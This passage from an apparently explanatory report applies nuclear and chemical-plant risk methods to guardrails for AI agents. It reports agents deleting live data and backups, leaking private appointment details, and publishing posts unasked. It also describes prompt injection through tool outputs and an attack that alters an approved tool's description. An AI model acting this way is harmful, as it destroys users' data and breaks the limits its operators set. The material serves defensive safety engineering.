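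The shared account also changes which repair helps most. In the first calculation, a backup that failed one-tenth as often would cut the risk by 90 percent. With the shared account included, the same improvement cuts the risk by only 8 percent, because the administrator's account can still delete the better backup. Putting the backups under a separate account would reduce the risk much more.

### The Reactor Safety Study

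Nuclear regulators faced this problem early because they had no history of reactor accidents to learn from. According to a LessWrong *Book Review* of a history of nuclear safety, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) imagined the worst thing that might realistically happen to a reactor, then asked designers to prove that the public would be safe even then. Engineers called this imagined event a design basis accident.

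*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) explains why regulators moved beyond this approach. In 1966, experts reviewing two large new reactors realized that a melted core might break through the containment building, which regulators had counted on to protect the public in every case. Regulators now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely, and they had no reliable way to calculate how unlikely. General Electric (GE), which built reactors, also argued that the chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious.

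The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the probabilities. The study took three years and involved 60 people. The NRC, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, published it in 1975 as WASH-1400, the *Reactor Safety Study*.

Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. The team used fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch. For the pressurized-water reactor the team examined, breaks of different sizes contributed as follows.

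| Diameter of the hole | Chance of the break, per year | Chance of a resulting core melt, per year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in a million |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in a million |
| Half an inch to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 in a million |

The smallest breaks were ten times as likely as the largest, and the emergency pumps that dealt with them were not much more reliable than those for the largest. The smallest breaks therefore contributed about seven times as much to the risk of a melted core. The study put the total risk from all causes at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, while regulators had thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event.

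The study also found a dangerous path through two valves in series, which kept the reactor's water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of an emergency cooling system built for 600. If one valve stuck open, nobody would be able to tell, and the plant would keep running with only the other valve for protection. If that valve then ruptured, the water would burst the emergency cooling system at a point outside the containment building. The break would drain the reactor, disable some of the pumps needed to refill it and let radioactive material escape.

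The study estimated the chance of this accident at 4 in a million per year and calculated that testing each valve separately every month would cut that chance by a factor of about 20. The argument for the test came entirely from analysis. According to *Reports on PRA Insights* (Stolz, 1986), a set of NRC drafts comparing 15 risk assessments, the finding led to a requirement that operators be able to test such valves.

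### What the critics found

The study's overall numbers held up less well. After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them, and the group reported in September 1978. The NRC's response is in a policy statement that one of its lawyers, Stephen Lewis (1979), sent to the parties in a licensing case.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the study had greatly understated the margins of error. They blamed inadequate data, questionable statistical methods and the difficulty of quantifying shared causes. Rasmussen's team had searched for shared causes at every stage, but this had not solved the problem.

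The reviewers also criticized the executive summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. They said it described the report poorly and didn't make the uncertainties clear enough. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. But the reviewers had called the combination of fault trees and event trees the best available tool where the data were adequate, and the NRC supported using it more widely.

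The accident at Three Mile Island began as a small leak about ten weeks later. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history (Bartel, 2016), credits the study with recognizing that small leaks could damage a core. However, the study had not identified a sequence in which operators misread the situation and turned off the pumps they needed, and it had analyzed a different manufacturer's reactor. Its ranking of small breaks above large ones was more useful than its list of particular accidents.

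After the accident, the NRC applied the study's findings in its regulations, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using risk assessment as widely as the methods and data allowed. Engineers now regard the study as the founding work of the field, even though the NRC had withdrawn its support for the study's best-known number.

Analysts can't prove that a fault tree is complete, as Rasmussen's team acknowledged. The team thought it was unlikely to have missed an accident that would greatly change the total, and it expected earthquakes and tornadoes to add little. But in a later assessment of the Indian Point 2 reactor in New York, included in Stolz's drafts, fires, earthquakes and high winds accounted for about 80 percent of the estimated risk of a core melt. An analyst who leaves out causes that start outside the equipment could therefore miss much of the risk, although the Indian Point result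 doesn't show that the 1975 figures were wrong for the two reactors the team studied.

### The dispute over failed shutdowns

When a reactor loses its supply of feedwater or has some other foreseeable upset, an automatic system is supposed to stop the nuclear reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that this system failed about once in a thousand attempts. GE put the chance at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. If 1,000 reactors each needed one such shutdown a year, there would be about one failure a year by Epler's estimate and one every 400 billion years by GE's.

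Multiplying failure probabilities can easily produce numbers as small as GE's. If a shutdown failed only when five independent parts all failed, and each part failed once in a thousand attempts, the shutdown would fail once in 10¹⁵ attempts. This isn't GE's actual calculation, but it shows how a calculation can make ordinary equipment seem almost perfect.

Epler had allowed for shared causes, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect present in every copy of a part. As Wellock notes, such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. If a shared defect disabled the system only once in 10,000 attempts, GE's figure would still be too low by a factor of about 40 billion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called GE's figure "nonsense." Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

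In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system failed twice in four days at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, both circuit breakers that should have triggered the shutdown failed to open because improper maintenance had worn out the relays that operated them. The same maintenance problem affected both breakers, so they were more likely to fail together than independent breakers would be. If each had failed independently once in a thousand attempts, both would have failed together once in a million.

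Salem's reactor came from Westinghouse, so its failures don't directly test GE's number. Two related failures at one plant can't establish a general rate either. But all four US reactor manufacturers had argued that a failed shutdown after a foreseeable upset was not credible, and the automatic system at Salem failed in the way Epler had described.

The NRC adopted a rule on failed shutdowns in June 1984, 15 years after Epler's warning. Inspecting the relays would have taken much less time than the argument over the number. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* counts another failure in June 1980 and argues that the rule came too late, because other measures had already reduced the hazard.

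An analyst who calculates an extremely small probability should consider the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a fault tree has missed a cause that would make the system fail 1 percent of the time. That possibility adds one in 100,000 to the estimated chance of failure, even if the tree gives one in a trillion.

### Unsafe actions without broken parts

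Fault trees are good for analyzing equipment failures, but harm can also occur when every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the source of the earlier advice to write down losses without naming their causes, covers both cases. It treats a system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, that issue commands and receive feedback about the results.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) outlines the steps. Analysts decide which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, then ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, for example because its feedback was late or misleading.

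Analysts can derive a constraint by stating the opposite of a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an example for advanced AI. The hazard is a model that has outgrown its safeguards, and the constraint is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the abilities and independence of the model in use.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply a version of STPA to an imagined calendar agent. A user schedules an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals details of the appointment. The calendar and email system both work correctly, and there is no attacker.

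Doshi and colleagues start by asking what the people affected would value. The user wants privacy, and the user's coworkers want to hear about changes promptly, so the possible losses are a leak and a missed meeting. The table applies STPA's four types of unsafe command to one action, emailing people about a rescheduled meeting. The first two constraints are simplified from the paper, and the other two extend its example.

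| How the action could be unsafe | What could happen | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't do it | A colleague arrives at the old time | Every change leads to an email to each attendee |
| The agent does it when it is unsafe | The email reveals the medical appointment | No email contains details that are private from its recipient |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The email goes out, but the calendar then rejects the change | The agent sends the email only after the calendar confirms the change |
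| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Two of five colleagues hear nothing | The task stays open until all the emails have gone out |

The first two constraints can conflict because an agent that always explains a change will sometimes reveal too much. Writing the constraints side by side exposes the conflict before anyone builds the agent.

Doshi and colleagues then used Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of events that break a rule. Without their constraints, Alloy quickly found ways for private data to reach an outside email. With the constraints, it found none within the limits of the search, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result depends on correct labels, since a rule about private data can't protect a private appointment that someone has mislabeled as public. Doshi and colleagues had not yet tried the rules on a working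 agent.

STPA would also have led analysts to consider what happens if the operators stop the emergency pumps too soon, a question that mattered at Three Mile Island. A fault tree can include that event, but only if the analyst thinks of it, whereas STPA requires the analyst to consider stopping too soon for every command that continues over time. But STPA produces a long list of unsafe actions with no probabilities to rank them. A designer can start with the commands whose effects are irreversible, then use fault trees to compare the ways each could go wrong.

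Going through every command takes a lot of work, and language models can help. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool of this kind and finds new hazards in the tool. For example, somebody could tamper with the system description and steer the analysis away from a real danger, or the tool could send out a report with unresolved errors.

### What red-teaming covers

Probabilities are especially hard to estimate when someone is trying to cause the harm. An attacker can look for a single weakness that defeats several safeguards at once, and can keep changing the attack until it works. The Reactor Safety Study left out deliberate acts.

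In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system cause harm or break its rules. A successful attempt proves that a harm path exists, which a fault tree can't do. But testers usually find only the kinds of harm they look for.

Kumar and colleagues examined this limit by comparing their Agent Incident Registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection tests. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that an agent might use for its user with 62 attacks. In every test, the attacker's instruction is hidden in the text a tool returns.

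The registry divides agent systems into 12 "attack surfaces," the places where an event can occur. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's tests to three of them: 434 to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. They matched none to the other nine, which include an agent's stored memory, add-ons and groups of agents working together.

All 1,054 InjecAgent tests involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete the wrong database when no one is attacking it. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker. Some were destructive commands, and others were posts that agents published without anyone telling them to.

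InjecAgent's purpose is to measure resistance to prompt injection, so this doesn't make it a bad test, but a good score shouldn't be treated as evidence of safety in general. The count of three surfaces depends on judgment, because InjecAgent runs in generic test software and Kumar and colleagues had to decide which products its tools most resembled. That decision doesn't affect the finding that InjecAgent lacks tests without an attacker.

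Kumar and colleagues suggest filling the gap by varying the agent's workload, permissions and recovery options, and the state of the system, without adding any hostile text. Testers could give an agent an ordinary cleanup task in a copy of the company's system where two databases have similar names, a key grants more access than its label indicates, or the latest backup is unusable. They would then check what the agent changed, as they would after an attack.

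Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry's counts to decide which tests to run first. The list of actions that could cause irreversible harm is a better starting point, since even a rare failure in one of those actions could be serious.

### What a clean test record can rule out

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without causing harm. If its true rate of harm were *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

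(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 trials, the upper limit is about 1 percent. At that rate, an agent that did 10,000 tasks a month would cause about 100 harms a month. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but we can't tell from the trials alone.

The same arithmetic applies to a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

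The rule also shows that operating experience could do little to test the Reactor Safety Study's main estimate, a core melt rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. When the study came out, US commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Supporting the study's estimate from a clean record alone would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years, or 600 years with 100 reactors running.

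Similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If an agent resisted all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on the attack success rate. But the tests reuse the same 62 attacks with different tools. If the tool made no difference to whether an attack worked, there would be only 62 independent trials, and the limit would be nearly 5 percent. Even that limit would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

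### The case for acting before an incident

Waiting for evidence is reasonable when people can easily reverse the harm. If an agent sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, its owner can move the file back and add a rule. But if the harm could kill someone or destroy the only copy of important data, a rule added after the first incident comes too late for the people affected.

A company also can't always wait long enough to learn whether a guardrail is worth its cost. Suppose a guardrail costs $20,000 a year and would halve the chance of a $50 million loss. It is worth its cost if the chance of that loss without the guardrail is more than 1 in 1,250 a year. To show from a record with no such losses that the chance was lower, the company would need about 3,750 years of operation, or 375 years with ten similar systems. The company therefore has to decide using analysis and tests, however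 uncertain they are.

Nuclear containment buildings are an example of a guardrail that came before the accident. In the 1960s GE wanted to rely on highly dependable emergency cooling instead of stronger containment. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, said research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur." Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, replied that GE undervalued independent defenses that worked in different ways. Regulators loosened their requirements somewhat but still insisted on containment. When the operators at Three Mile Island turned down the emergency pumps in 1979, the containment building was there to hold back radioactive material.

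Doshi and colleagues similarly argue that when AI agents handle medical records or customer data, even a small chance of a leak may be unacceptable. They prefer rules that block unsafe transfers outright over filters that catch most of them. In some high-stakes settings, they would give agents very little independence or not use them at all.

The main objection is that people can imagine an unlimited number of disasters and cannot guard against all of them. Precautions can also cause harm, as the die-casting plant's steel pole did, or draw attention away from more likely accidents, as preparing for large pipe breaks did at Three Mile Island.

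The possible severity of a harm doesn't justify a guardrail on its own. Someone should also be able to describe the harm path step by step and show that each step can happen, and should check whether the guardrail would create a new danger. The two valves in the Reactor Safety Study met the first two requirements, and the remedy was a monthly test. An agent that can delete both a live database and its backups, but needs to do neither for its job, is an equally strong case. The company can remove those permissions without first estimating how likely the agent is to use them.

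## Choosing the constraint and the point where it acts

A company usually finds more harm paths than it can deal with at once. It can rank them by estimating how much permanent loss each causes in a month, then start with the largest. This works well for frequent harms but can go badly wrong for rare, severe ones.

### Ranking two harm paths

The expected loss from a path is the product of four numbers:

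expected loss = attempts × chance of completion × unrecoverable share × size of loss

An attempt is any time the agent starts down the path, even if a guardrail stops it. The chance of completion is the fraction of attempts that end in harm. The unrecoverable share is the fraction of completed events that nobody can undo. It depends on backups and the other conditions used earlier to grade reversibility. The size of the loss is the average loss per unrecoverable event.

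Suppose an agent manages a company's cloud systems. On path A, a hidden instruction in a web page makes the agent change a setting. On path B, the agent deletes live data instead of test data. The figures below are invented, and the losses are in thousands of dollars.

| One month | Path A: injected settings change | Path B: deletion in the wrong environment |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 4 |
| Chance of completion | 5% | 50% |
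| Unrecoverable share | 10% | 40% |
| Size of loss | 10 | 100 |
| Expected loss | 1 | 80 |

Path B causes 80 times as much permanent loss as path A, but a company that counted only attempts would start with path A because it has five times as many.

The result is based on one completed event on path A and two on path B, so chance could have affected it a lot. A month with two deletions is reasonably consistent with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 a month, which puts path B's expected loss between about 10 and 290. The same calculation puts path A's expected loss at no more than about 6, so path B still ranks first if the other figures are right.

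The formula leaves out the cost of recovery. PocketOS got its database back, so it would score zero for permanent loss, even though its customers lost a Saturday. A company should add up recovery costs separately, because a path that constantly needs cheap repairs may also deserve a guardrail.

### How a rare loss reverses the ranking

Most of the settings on path A do little damage, but suppose one of them could make the company's customer records public, so that each completed event on path A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 100,000, or $100 million. At one completed event a month, this adds 1 × 1/1,000 × 100,000 = 100. Path A's expected loss rises from 1 to 101 and now exceeds path B's.

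The month's records would look the same with or without this danger. Path A overtakes path B if the chance of the severe loss exceeds about 1 in 1,270 per completed event. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is lower would require about 3,800 completed events without a severe loss, which would take more than 300 years to collect.

The average also describes path A poorly. Path A costs very little in nearly every month, but over ten years it has about an 11 percent chance of causing at least one $100 million loss. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should give that loss even more weight than it has in the average.

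However, anyone can reverse a ranking by imagining a large enough disaster. If each completed deletion on path B also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 100,000, path B's total would rise to 280 and it would rank first again. So the company should look for severe outcomes on every path, and count an outcome only if someone can show how each step leading to it could happen.

For path A, that means checking whether the agent's account can change who sees the customer records, which might take an afternoon. If it can't, the severe loss can't happen this way. If it can, and the agent doesn't need that permission, the company can remove it. This would prevent the severe loss on this path even if hidden instructions still cause minor trouble.

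Measured frequency is a good guide to where routine losses come from, but severe outcomes need a separate list. If the fixes are cheap, the company can work through both lists at once. If it has to choose, it should compare how much expected loss each guardrail would prevent relative to its cost, since the path that causes the most losses may also be the most expensive to fix.

### Five ways to interrupt a path

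A guardrail can reduce any of the four numbers in the formula. The next table shows how five options might affect path B, again with invented figures.

| Option | Effect on path B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's access to live data | No attempt can succeed | 0 |
| Keep deleted data for a week | Unrecoverable share falls from 40% to 4% | 8 |
| Block any deletion of live data | Completion falls from 50% to 5% | 8 |
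| Ask a person before each deletion | Completion falls from 50% to 20% | 32 |
| Warn the agent about live data | Attempts fall from 4 to 2 | 40 |

Removing the permission is usually the best choice if the agent doesn't need it. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out a similar order of preference. Operators should eliminate a hazard if they can, for example by switching to a hydraulic fluid that doesn't burn. If they can't, they should reduce it, and only then rely on controlling it. Among the guide's controls, engineered protection ranks above procedures that people have to follow.

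Wang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping production passwords and keys in an account that the agent can't use. An agent cleaning up test data then couldn't delete live data, whatever it misunderstood. If the agent occasionally needs the access for legitimate work, somebody may restore it for one job and forget to remove it, so temporary access should expire automatically.

If the agent needs to delete things, making deletion reversible lets it keep working without interruption. This protects the data only if someone notices a mistaken deletion within the recovery period and the agent's account cannot erase the saved copy. It does not help with leaks, which cannot be undone.

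Blocking works best where the effect would occur. A database server can refuse to delete live data however the request arrives, whereas a filter on the agent's commands has to recognize every way of making that request. But the server needs live data to be labeled accurately, and a block also stops the occasional deletion the company wants.

Human approval suits rare actions whose effects are easy to judge. The request should describe the result, such as "delete 1.9 million rows from the live course database," because many people can't work that out from a command. If requests arrive all day, users are likely to approve them without reading, as many did in the file-related reports.

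A warning is easy to add, but some models in the rebuilt incidents took the harmful step even after one, so it shouldn't be the only protection against a severe loss.

The guardrail's position along the path also matters. Early on, there is plenty of time to intervene but little evidence that anything is wrong. For example, reading a customer list is usually innocent, and asking about it each time would annoy people. Just before the list leaves the company, the guardrail can check what is going out and to whom, but if that check fails, there may be no later chance to prevent the loss. A sensible default is to act at the last point where someone can still prevent the loss, or earlier if the check there is unreliable or the harm would be extreme.

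### Holding file changes for review

Sometimes a designer can move that last point. Zhong and colleagues did this for files with YoloFS, which sits between an agent and the computer's real files. When the agent edits, deletes or renames something, YoloFS stores the change separately. The agent sees the changed version and keeps working, but the original stays as it was until the user accepts the changes, which the agent can't do itself.

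YoloFS also saves the state of the files after each command and gives the agent a list of what changed. The agent can then restore an earlier state if a command did something unexpected. This addresses a common problem in the 290 reports, which is that neither the agent nor the user could tell from a command what it would do.

Reading a secret needs different treatment, because nobody can undo it. When a program tries to read a file in a sensitive location, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user for permission. If an agent builds a program with a malicious component that tries to read the user's login key, the user sees the request and can refuse it and block later attempts. YoloFS refuses the request if the user doesn't answer in time.

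Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For instance, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the program and asked the user first.

With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks without being told to look for destructive changes. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal. In one of them, a script copied a program's source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original folder, which the agent took to be part of the deployment. The original files were still safe because YoloFS was holding the changes for the user to review.

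The 11 tasks show that delaying a change can protect files even when the agent misjudges it. They don't show how often users would catch those mistakes, since no real user reviewed the three remaining cases. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to spot. A list of 500 changed files could be as hard to review as a complicated command. The same team also designed both the tasks and the filesystem.

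To test whether YoloFS's protection interfered with routine work, Zhong and colleagues ran 112 tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99 percent of them with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. YoloFS might not save time for users of every agent, since OpenAI's Codex completed every task without it and also averaged 0.4 interventions.

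The reduction came mainly from YoloFS asking about files outside the project and not about work inside it, where it could reverse any change. A password stored inside the project folder would therefore need its own rule.

YoloFS wouldn't have prevented the deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club or PocketOS, because those involved online services rather than files on the user's computer. The services would have to hold the changes themselves, as Railway now does when someone deletes a volume through its API.

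### Defenses in the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of guardrails in about half of their rebuilt incidents. They took these guardrails from the original reports or from vendors' fixes, and tested four kinds. The first kind uses instructions and labels to tell the model what to avoid or which text to distrust. The second checks tools, with measures such as lists of allowed actions, spending limits and narrower access keys. The third requires a user to confirm an action. The fourth, data-flow tracking, records where information came from and uses that record to restrict where it can go.

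The table adds up the results for all five models.

| Defense | Harmful sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | 26 of 198 | 13% |
| Checks on tools | 26 of 730 | 4% |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | 0% |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions under instructions or labels. Those two models also followed untrusted text most readily, so this result is expected if a defense depends on the model's cooperation.

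The ranking is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues used different defenses in different incidents, so the tool checks may have faced harder cases than the other defenses did. The two zeros also rest on only about nine distinct situations per model, because the 27 confirmed sessions include repeated runs, at three per situation.

The confirming user was a program that approved only actions the task had asked for. It never got tired or accepted a convincing but wrong explanation. The zero therefore shows what careful confirmation could achieve, and real users would probably do worse.

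One pair of tests was much closer to a controlled comparison. In both, a user approved a tool once and an attacker later changed it. When the approval was tied to the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions, because the name stayed the same. When the approval was tied to a hash, a short code computed from the tool's description and checked at every use, harm occurred in 0 of 16 sessions, because changing the description changed the hash and invalidated the approval.

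Both versions required approval, so the difference came from what each one monitored. An attacker could still get past the better version by changing what the tool does without changing its description, which would leave the hash intact. Guarding against that would require checking the tool's code or limiting what the tool can reach.

When Wang and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defenses, some of the harm returned, mainly where a check had matched the form of an action. They didn't test confirmation against adapted attacks.

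Safety also has a cost if the agent finishes less work. The table shows how many sessions ended with the user's task complete.

| Model | No defense | User confirms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

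Only GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share with confirmation. Wang and colleagues think it probably stopped and waited for an answer, or the simulated user refused a step the task needed. With 27 sessions, the drop could also be due to chance. The other four models' higher rates don't show that confirmation helped them, because the two columns cover different mixes of incidents.

For GPT-5.6-luna, the completion rate was 57 of 120 (48 percent) with checks on tools and 18 of 27 (67 percent) with data-flow tracking. These figures give no sign that tracking greatly reduces task completion, but they leave out the work of installing it and labeling the data correctly. They also leave out the user's time, because a task completed after six interruptions counts the same as one completed without any.

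### Deciding how much protection is enough

A ranking shows where to start but not when to stop, which chemical plants often decide using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Analysts estimate how often something could start an accident, multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails, and compare the result with a target. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes LOPA as using order-of-magnitude estimates and conservative rules for combining them.

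LOPA became the recommended method for British fuel depots after an overfilled gasoline tank caused a huge explosion at Buncefield in December 2005. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through an imaginary depot of the same kind. Ships deliver gasoline 50 times a year. In 1 delivery out of 200, somebody opens the valves to the wrong tank, which may already be full, so this mistake happens an average of 0.25 times a year.

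Three safeguards could stop the overflow: a high-level alarm that an operator responds to, a separate check by a worker in the field, and an automatic shut-off. Chambers assumes each fails one time in ten. An explosion like Buncefield's also needs calm weather, which has a 3 percent chance, and a source of ignition, which has an 80 percent chance. The result is

0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.000006

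or 6 explosions in a million years. The target is 0.1 in a million years, because people outside the depot could die. To meet it for this cause alone, the depot would need another safeguard that failed no more than 1 time in 60.

But other causes can overfill the same tank.

| Cause | Times a year | Chance the alarm fails | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low | 0.014 | Certain | 3.3 |
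| Wrong tank | 0.25 | 1 in 10 | 6.0 |
| Free space miscalculated | 0.25 | 1 in 10 | 6.0 |
| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | 1 in 10 | 6.0 |
| Tank valve fails open | 0.003 | No credit given | 0.7 |
| All causes | | | 21.9 |

Together they require a safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 219. If the depot designed for the worst single cause and installed a safeguard that failed 1 time in 60, its total risk would be nearly four times the target. Similarly, an agent could delete a database by mistake, through a faulty script or because of a planted instruction, and a guardrail that is good enough for each cause separately may not be good enough for all of them.

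In the gauge's row, the alarm relies on that same gauge, so a stuck gauge disables the alarm, and Chambers gives it no credit. AIChE's *LOPA* counts a safeguard as a layer only if it would prevent the harm when it works, is independent of the original cause and the other layers, and can be audited.

Many sets of agent guardrails would fail the test of independence. Suppose a company tells an agent not to delete live data, has the agent review its own plan, and asks a person to approve the plan after reading the agent's explanation. If the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy, all three can fail together. In its slides, HSE (2016) warns of a similar difficulty in plants, where the same operator may both run the process and guard against mistakes in running it. A server that blocks the deletion would be a separate layer, as long as the agent can't change the server's rules.

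Real analyses often fall short of the method. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies of fuel depots in detail. Most used some unsuitable or very uncertain data. Some split a cause into several parts and assumed the parts were independent, which may have made the accident look much too unlikely. Only one study tested how changing an assumption affected the result, and it varied a single number.

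The consultants who did most of these studies had generally recommended highly reliable overfill protection anyway. Chambers and colleagues thought this was a good position given the problems. Erring toward more protection is reasonable if the numbers are weak.

LOPA suits path B better than path A. A failure rate of one in ten makes sense for mistakes that occur roughly at random, but an attacker who finds the one input in ten that gets through can keep using it.

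### Adding and removing guardrails

Weak evidence can justify adding a guardrail because a missing one can allow an irreversible loss, while an unnecessary one wastes some time and money and the company can remove it later.

British safety law includes a similar preference. Employers must reduce risks to people until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. ONR asks what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't be done. The duty covers reasonably foreseeable dangers even if they have never caused harm.

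HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now-withdrawn note for inspectors, gives rough numbers. For small risks, inspectors should require a measure if it costs no more than the harm it would prevent, and possibly up to twice as much. For risks close to intolerable, the multiple is at least ten. When the uncertainty is large or the worst case could harm many people, inspectors should require any measure that looks reasonable at first sight.

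These rules protect people from injury and death. A company doesn't need to spend ten times what ordinary files are worth to protect them, but it might still choose a high multiple for medical records or anything else whose loss would harm people outside the company.

Removing a guardrail needs stronger evidence than a clean record, which may only show that the guardrail is working. On path A, a severe loss could be likely enough to dominate the ranking and still not occur for decades. The HSE note treats relaxing a safeguard as exceptional. Its two examples are changes in the danger itself: new evidence that a chemical is much less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

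For an agent, comparable evidence would be that it no longer has access to live data, or that another guardrail has been shown to stop the same harm. A calculation that the guardrail costs more than it saves would be weaker evidence. UKOPA (2025), guidance from an association of British pipeline operators, warns that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument for a decision about risk and shouldn't be used to undermine existing standards.

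Guardrails will pile up if they are easy to add and hard to remove, and too many interruptions can lead users to switch off all the protection at once. A guardrail can also cause harm directly. ONR tells operators to consider new risks from their safety measures, including what happens when one activates at the wrong time. An automatic block that stops an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

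A company should remove a guardrail promptly if there is good evidence that it causes more harm than it prevents. More often, the company should replace it with one that protects the same path but causes less harm. For example, a company whose staff approve every file edit could hold the edits for a single review at the end, and still require immediate approval for reading secrets and sending data outside. Staff would handle fewer approval requests, and irreversible actions would still need permission.

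## Testing the guardrail and measuring again after changes

A guardrail that stops 500 actions a week may prevent 500 losses or none, because the actions it stops might have been harmless or failed anyway. To find out how much harm it prevents, a tester has to run the same cases with the guardrail on and off and compare the outcomes.

### Four things to measure

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
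|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | Cases that end in harm with the guardrail on | Cases in which harm is possible |
| False stops | Harmless actions that the guardrail stops | All harmless actions |
| Delay | Extra time, including time spent waiting for a person | Each task |
| Lost work | Tasks that the agent would have finished without the guardrail | All tasks |

Missed harm includes cases where the guardrail raised a flag but the harm happened anyway, perhaps because a user approved the action. False stops and lost work also need separate counts, because a false stop might delay someone by ten seconds, while a correct stop can lead to lost work if the agent abandons the rest of the job.

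A guardrail with a low false-stop rate can still produce many false stops. Suppose a company's agents take a million harmless actions and 20 harmful ones in a month. A guardrail that stops 1 percent of the harmless actions and 90 percent of the harmful ones would stop 10,000 harmless actions and 18 harmful ones.

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful actions | 18 | 2 |

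Only one stop in 557 is genuine. Checking every stop, at a minute each, would take 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging this guardrail, because it makes the right decision 99 percent of the time, but a guardrail that never stopped anything would be right 99.998 percent of the time.

The company could instead apply the guardrail only to irreversible actions, which made up about 0.8 percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. If the share were the same here and included all 20 harmful actions, the guardrail would make about 80 false stops and 18 correct ones. The number of false stops may be higher, because harmless irreversible actions tend to look dangerous and the guardrail could stop more than 1 percent of them. The company can check this by having the guardrail record what it would have stopped during ordinary work before letting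 it stop anything.

### Unsafe instructions and actual harm

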